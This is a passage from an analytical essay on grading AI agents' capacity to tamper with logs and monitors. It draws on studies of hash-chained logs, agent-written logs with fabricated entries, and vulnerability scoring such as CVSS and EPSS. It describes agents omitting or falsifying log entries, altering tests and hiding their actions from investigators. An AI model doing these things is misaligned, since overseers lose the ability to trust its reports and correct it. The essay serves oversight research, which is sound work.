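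*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested such protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain log revealed none of the changes. A hash chain revealed 90% of edits and deletions, missing only changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to expose them. Sealing the entries in batches raised this to 100%. But a second, internally consistent version of the log still passed every check until the researchers compared it with fingerprints stored outside the system, in this case on a public blockchain.

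A log's reliability also depends on who writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A hash chain can protect only recorded entries, whether true or false. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre wants logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

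However, a gap between two copies doesn't prove tampering. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. An assessor should measure this ordinary loss before treating a missing entry as suspicious.

### A likelihood ratio for each level

A yes-or-no flag has two likelihood ratios, one for its presence and one for its absence. A graded measure has one for each level. Each ratio is the share of risky deployments that fall at that level divided by the share of safe deployments that do.

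In the running example at 95% prevalence, 428 of 10,000 deployments are risky. Suppose an assessor divides the 9,500 flagged deployments into three levels, with these invented risks:

| What the agent can alter | Deployments | Risky | Risk | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 500 | 0.6 | 0.125% | 0.03 |
| Files and tests only | 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 0.46 |
| Its own log as well | 3,500 | 175 | 5% | 1.18 |
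| Logs and monitors, with no independent copy | 1,000 | 152.5 | 15.25% | 4.02 |

For the highest level, the calculation is:

(152.5 / 428.1) / (847.5 / 9,571.9) = 4.02

The odds of risk across all deployments are about 1 to 22. By Bayes' rule, multiplying them by 4.02 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of 15.25%. An agent that can alter only files and tests is now less likely than average to be in a risky deployment, even though it is still flagged.

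The flag's ratio of 1.05 is the average of the ratios at the three levels (0.46, 1.18 and 4.02), weighted by the number of safe deployments at each level, so it does not show how much the levels differ.

With 2,000 inspections, the assessor could cover the whole highest level and 1,000 deployments from the level below, and would find about 203 risky ones, compared with 90 from inspecting flagged deployments at random. The share of tied pairs drops from about 95% to 29%. The area under the curve rises from 0.53 to 0.71, which is still below the 0.85 that the plain flag achieved at 20% prevalence.

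All of this depends on the assumed risks. The next table keeps the same levels and the same 428 risky deployments but changes how steeply risk rises with capacity:

| | Steep rise | Slight rise | No rise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk, files and tests only | 2% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Risk, own log as well | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Risk, no independent copy | 15.25% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, highest level | 4.02 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
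| Area under the curve | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Risky deployments found in 2,000 inspections | 203 | 115 | 90 |

If all flagged deployments are equally risky, the grades add no information about risk. We don't know which column is closest to the truth. The coding experiments varied access to tests but hardly examined logs or monitors, so there is no evidence yet for a figure like 15.25%. The deployments with the widest access could even be the least risky, if companies give that access to the agents they have tested most.

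### The AI Risk Quadrant

The AI Risk Quadrant, which Neelou and colleagues released in June 2026, shows how grades can separate agents that a yes-or-no condition groups together. It covers 100 agents in ten classes and concerns attacks by outsiders, mainly through hostile text that the agent reads, not deception by the agent itself. Ninety-eight of the agents combine private data, untrusted content and the ability to run tools. The report calls this combination the lethal trifecta, though Adversa AI's scoring rules define the third part as a channel for sending data out.

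The scoring rules give each agent three grades:

- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, covers how easily an attacker could take over the agent. It combines ten weighted factors and adds penalties for published attacks.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, covers the damage a hijacked agent could do. It combines six factors, each scored from 0 to 4. For code execution, 0 means none, 2 a shell limited to the working folder, and 4 a shell with administrator rights.
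- Defence (D), from 0 to 15, adds up five factors scored from 0 to 3: input filtering, isolation, approval, output filtering and monitoring.

The agents divide into four groups, with cut-offs at 5 for attack surface and 7 for defence:

| | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Larger attack surface | 40 | 11 |
| Smaller attack surface | 16 | 33 |

This is a much wider spread than 98 to 2, but the attack-surface score separates the agents less well than it appears to. Any agent with the trifecta automatically scores at least 4.8 for attack surface, so the yes-or-no condition still sets a floor under the graded score. If that rule applied to all 98, at least 47 of the 49 agents in the bottom row, nearly half of all the agents, scored between 4.8 and the cut-off of 5. The defence grade, which divides the agents 44 to 56, provides most of the useful separation.

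The framework also combines the three grades into one number:

score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is supposed to be better. The score expresses how much risk a company can reasonably take on with the agent, so powerful agents score higher, particularly if they are well defended. That makes it a poor measure of danger. An agent with an attack surface of 8, a defence of 3 and a blast radius of 3 scores 1.9, which Adversa AI's reading guide labels "critical risk". If only its blast radius changes, rising to 8, it scores 5.2, or "low risk". An assessor should use the separate grades instead of the score.

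Neelou and colleagues report that, among agents that run tools, sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a cloud system or container cuts it by about 6. The assessments behind these factors count isolation as a defence, so some of the reduction may result from the scoring method. A test of isolation would compare how often isolated and unisolated agents were actually compromised.

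Adversa AI's grades take past attacks into account, but its rules don't describe any check of whether agents graded high-risk had more incidents afterwards, and nobody appears to have tested this. Adversa AI acknowledges in the rules that the weights reflect editorial judgement and that two raters may disagree. AI models do most of the scoring, and people review the results that the system flags.

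The publisher, Adversa AI, also has a commercial interest because it sells AI security services. All three named authors are affiliated with the company, although the report is presented as independent and lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST. A finding that only 11 of 100 agents are both capable and well defended is good for Adversa AI's business. That interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and the company has published its formulas, so outsiders can find problems like the one with the combined score.

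None of the grades measures tamper capacity directly. The monitoring scale runs from no logging to a full audit trail with automated responses, but none of its levels depends on whether the agent can alter the trail.

### Severity ratings and exploit prediction

People in software security have used graded scores for longer and have checked them against outcomes, which agent scores lack. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Many organisations fix everything rated 7 or higher, but only a small fraction of flaws are ever attacked. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its makers fit it to attack attempts recorded by sensors around the world.

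*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared severity scores with EPSS on about 192,000 flaws. It uses "coverage" for the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects (its sensitivity) and "efficiency" for the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited. Selecting every flaw with a severity of 7 or higher meant selecting 58.1% of all flaws, and it covered 82.1% of the exploited ones. EPSS reached the same coverage by selecting 7.3% of all flaws. When each method was limited to about 15% of flaws, severity had a coverage of 33.5% and an efficiency of 6.1%, compared with 90.4% and 24.1% for EPSS.

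One rule in their comparison closely resembles the tamper flag. It selects every flaw that an attacker can exploit without an account on the target system. Not needing an account makes an attack easier, but 70% of flaws have this property. The rule catches 88.1% of exploited flaws, but only 5.1% of the flaws it selects were exploited that month, compared with about 4% of all flaws. Its positive likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.25.

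Severity ratings do better when an assessor uses their levels. Pinto, in *Evaluating Vulnerability Prioritization Strategies Based on CVSS and EPSS*, examined 31,779 flaws from 2024, of which 156 were in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A cut-off of 5 selects 87% of the flaws and has a likelihood ratio of 1.14. Pinto's counts also give a ratio for each band:

| Severity | Flaws | Known exploited | Likelihood ratio |
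|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 5 | 4,064 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 to 6.9 | 14,183 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 7 to 8.9 | 10,818 | 66 | 1.24 |
| 9 to 10 | 2,714 | 64 | 4.90 |

The pattern closely resembles the one in the invented tamper levels, which shows that a steep rise of this kind can occur in real data, but it isn't evidence that tamper capacity rises this way.

Pinto's results are less favourable to EPSS. An EPSS cut-off of 0.10% has a likelihood ratio of about 31, but it selects only 41 of the 156 exploited flaws. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05% selects 3,740 flaws, including 62 of the exploited ones. A severity of 9 or higher selects fewer flaws (2,714) but includes slightly more of the exploited ones (64). Pinto used the first EPSS score after each flaw's publication, when little data on the flaw was available, and 40 of the 156 were already in the catalogue when that score was issued.

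Other critics also find that EPSS reacts late. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) looked at 250 flaws added to the same catalogue between March 2023 and July 2024. More than two-thirds had an EPSS score below 36% just before they were added. That cut-off is high, since Jacobs and colleagues reached 82% coverage with a cut-off of only 8.8%. But NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) also states that EPSS has "known inaccurate values" and proposes another measure to use with it.

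Results also depend on what counts as exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt, successful or not, and found almost 8,000 exploited flaws in one month. The government catalogue is much narrower. A severity cut-off of 7 has an efficiency of about 6% in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which uses sensor data, but under 1% in Pinto's study. Results for tamper grades would depend just as much on how a risky deployment is defined, since counting every undisclosed cheat would give different ratios from counting only falsified logs.

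### Saturation, thin data and shaded answers

Grades can saturate just as the flag did, if most deployments reach the highest level. Suppose a popular coding agent starts to keep its only log on the user's machine, and the highest level in the invented example grows from 1,000 deployments to 8,000. Of the other 2,000 deployments, 500 can alter nothing, 500 can alter only files and tests, and 1,000 can also alter their own logs. If the risk at each level stays the same, the highest level's likelihood ratio falls from 4.02 to 1.23.

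Coarse scales already come close to grouping most agents together. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has three tiers for what an agent may do: read or advise, create and modify content, or carry out full transactions. Nearly every coding agent would be in the middle tier or above. Adversa AI grades approval systems out of 3, and allows at most 1 point if users can bypass the system in one step or if it has a permanent "always allow" button. This rule is sensible, but it may give most coding agents the same low grade.

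A level can also empty out because deployments have become safer. If every deployer starts copying logs to a protected server, hardly any deployments will remain at the highest level, and the scale will separate deployments less.

Finer scales saturate later but need more outcome data, which are already hard to get for the flag. The four parts in the first table have 5, 3, 3 and 3 levels, which makes 135 combinations, so the 428 risky deployments in the example would average about three per combination. Even with the simple four-level scale, the risk at each level is hard to estimate from a modest survey. Among 1,000 deployments, about 100 would be at the highest level. If 15 of those were risky, the true risk at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, and the likelihood ratio anywhere from roughly 2 to nearly 7.

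Software security has far more data, but its studies can still have few exploited flaws to work with. The third version of EPSS used 6.4 million records of exploitation. *Ties at the Top* (2026) covers 38,368 flaws from 2025 that were not yet known to be exploited at its cut-off, and only 40 of them counted as exploited during the study's follow-up period.

Agents at the highest level are also the most able to hide what they did. If investigators detected 80% of risky deployments at the lowest flagged level and 40% at the highest, true risks of 2% and 15.25% would be measured as 1.6% and 6.1%. The measured risks would still rank the two levels correctly, but the gap between them would be much smaller.

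Deployers who grade themselves have a reason to choose the lower of two plausible levels. Suppose half of the 1,000 deployments at the highest level falsely report keeping an independent copy, which moves them down a level, and that they include 120 of the highest level's 152.5 risky deployments. The 500 that remain then have a risk of 6.5%, while the level below has a risk of 7.4%, so the assessor would conclude that agents with wider access are safer.

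Adversa AI limits this problem by capping grades according to the evidence. A defence can earn 3 points only if the public can verify it, 2 if the vendor documents it in technical detail, and 1 if an assessor infers it from the design. A strong defence therefore gets a low grade if the evidence for it is private. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Neelou explains that verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential documents. By that standard, 83% of the defence points in the assessment have no public support.

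A checklist that assigns the worst level to every unproven case could give nearly every deployment that rating from the start. Assessors inside a company can instead try to alter the dummy records themselves. They can reserve an "unknown" level for deployments they haven't tested and estimate its risk separately.

### When to redraw a grade

An assessor should split a level once it covers more than half of all deployments, because knowing that a deployment belongs to that level can then no longer double its estimated risk. In the invented example, the files-and-tests level is already at that limit. It could naturally be split by whether the evaluator restores the approved tests before scoring.

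The assessor should merge two neighbouring levels when each has had enough risky deployments to compare, perhaps a few dozen, and their risks are still about equal. If the risks have shifted but still differ between levels, the assessor can keep the levels and re-estimate the ratios.

Graders should reassess a product without waiting for outcome data if the vendor moves its logs, changes its default approval mode or gives its agent a new tool, because the old grade may no longer match the agent's access. Neelou and colleagues advise a new assessment after every major release and at least once a quarter. They also advise grading each product both as the vendor ships it and as the customer has set it up, since the two can differ widely.

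The makers of EPSS have refitted it several times. Empirical Security, which maintains the model and sells support for it, acknowledged that the third version had become slightly less accurate over two years. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares the two latest versions on the same data from May 2026. The fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1. Assessors should likewise compare old and new tamper grades on the same deployments, or they may mistake a change in the deployments for an improvement in the scale.

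They should also test new levels on outcomes they didn't use to set the cut-offs, because cut-offs chosen to fit one set of incidents will look better on that set than on the next. Jacobs and colleagues trained their final model on data up to the end of October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December.

Redrawing the grades is much easier if the assessor has kept the original answers as well as the grade. When CVSS moved to version 3, 73,327 older flaws had ratings only under version 2. To use them, Jacobs and colleagues had to train a separate model to guess the new ratings, and it got every component right only 74.9% of the time. For tamper capacity, the answers worth keeping are which records the agent's account could change, who approved its changes, what the isolation blocked, and where the independent copy was.
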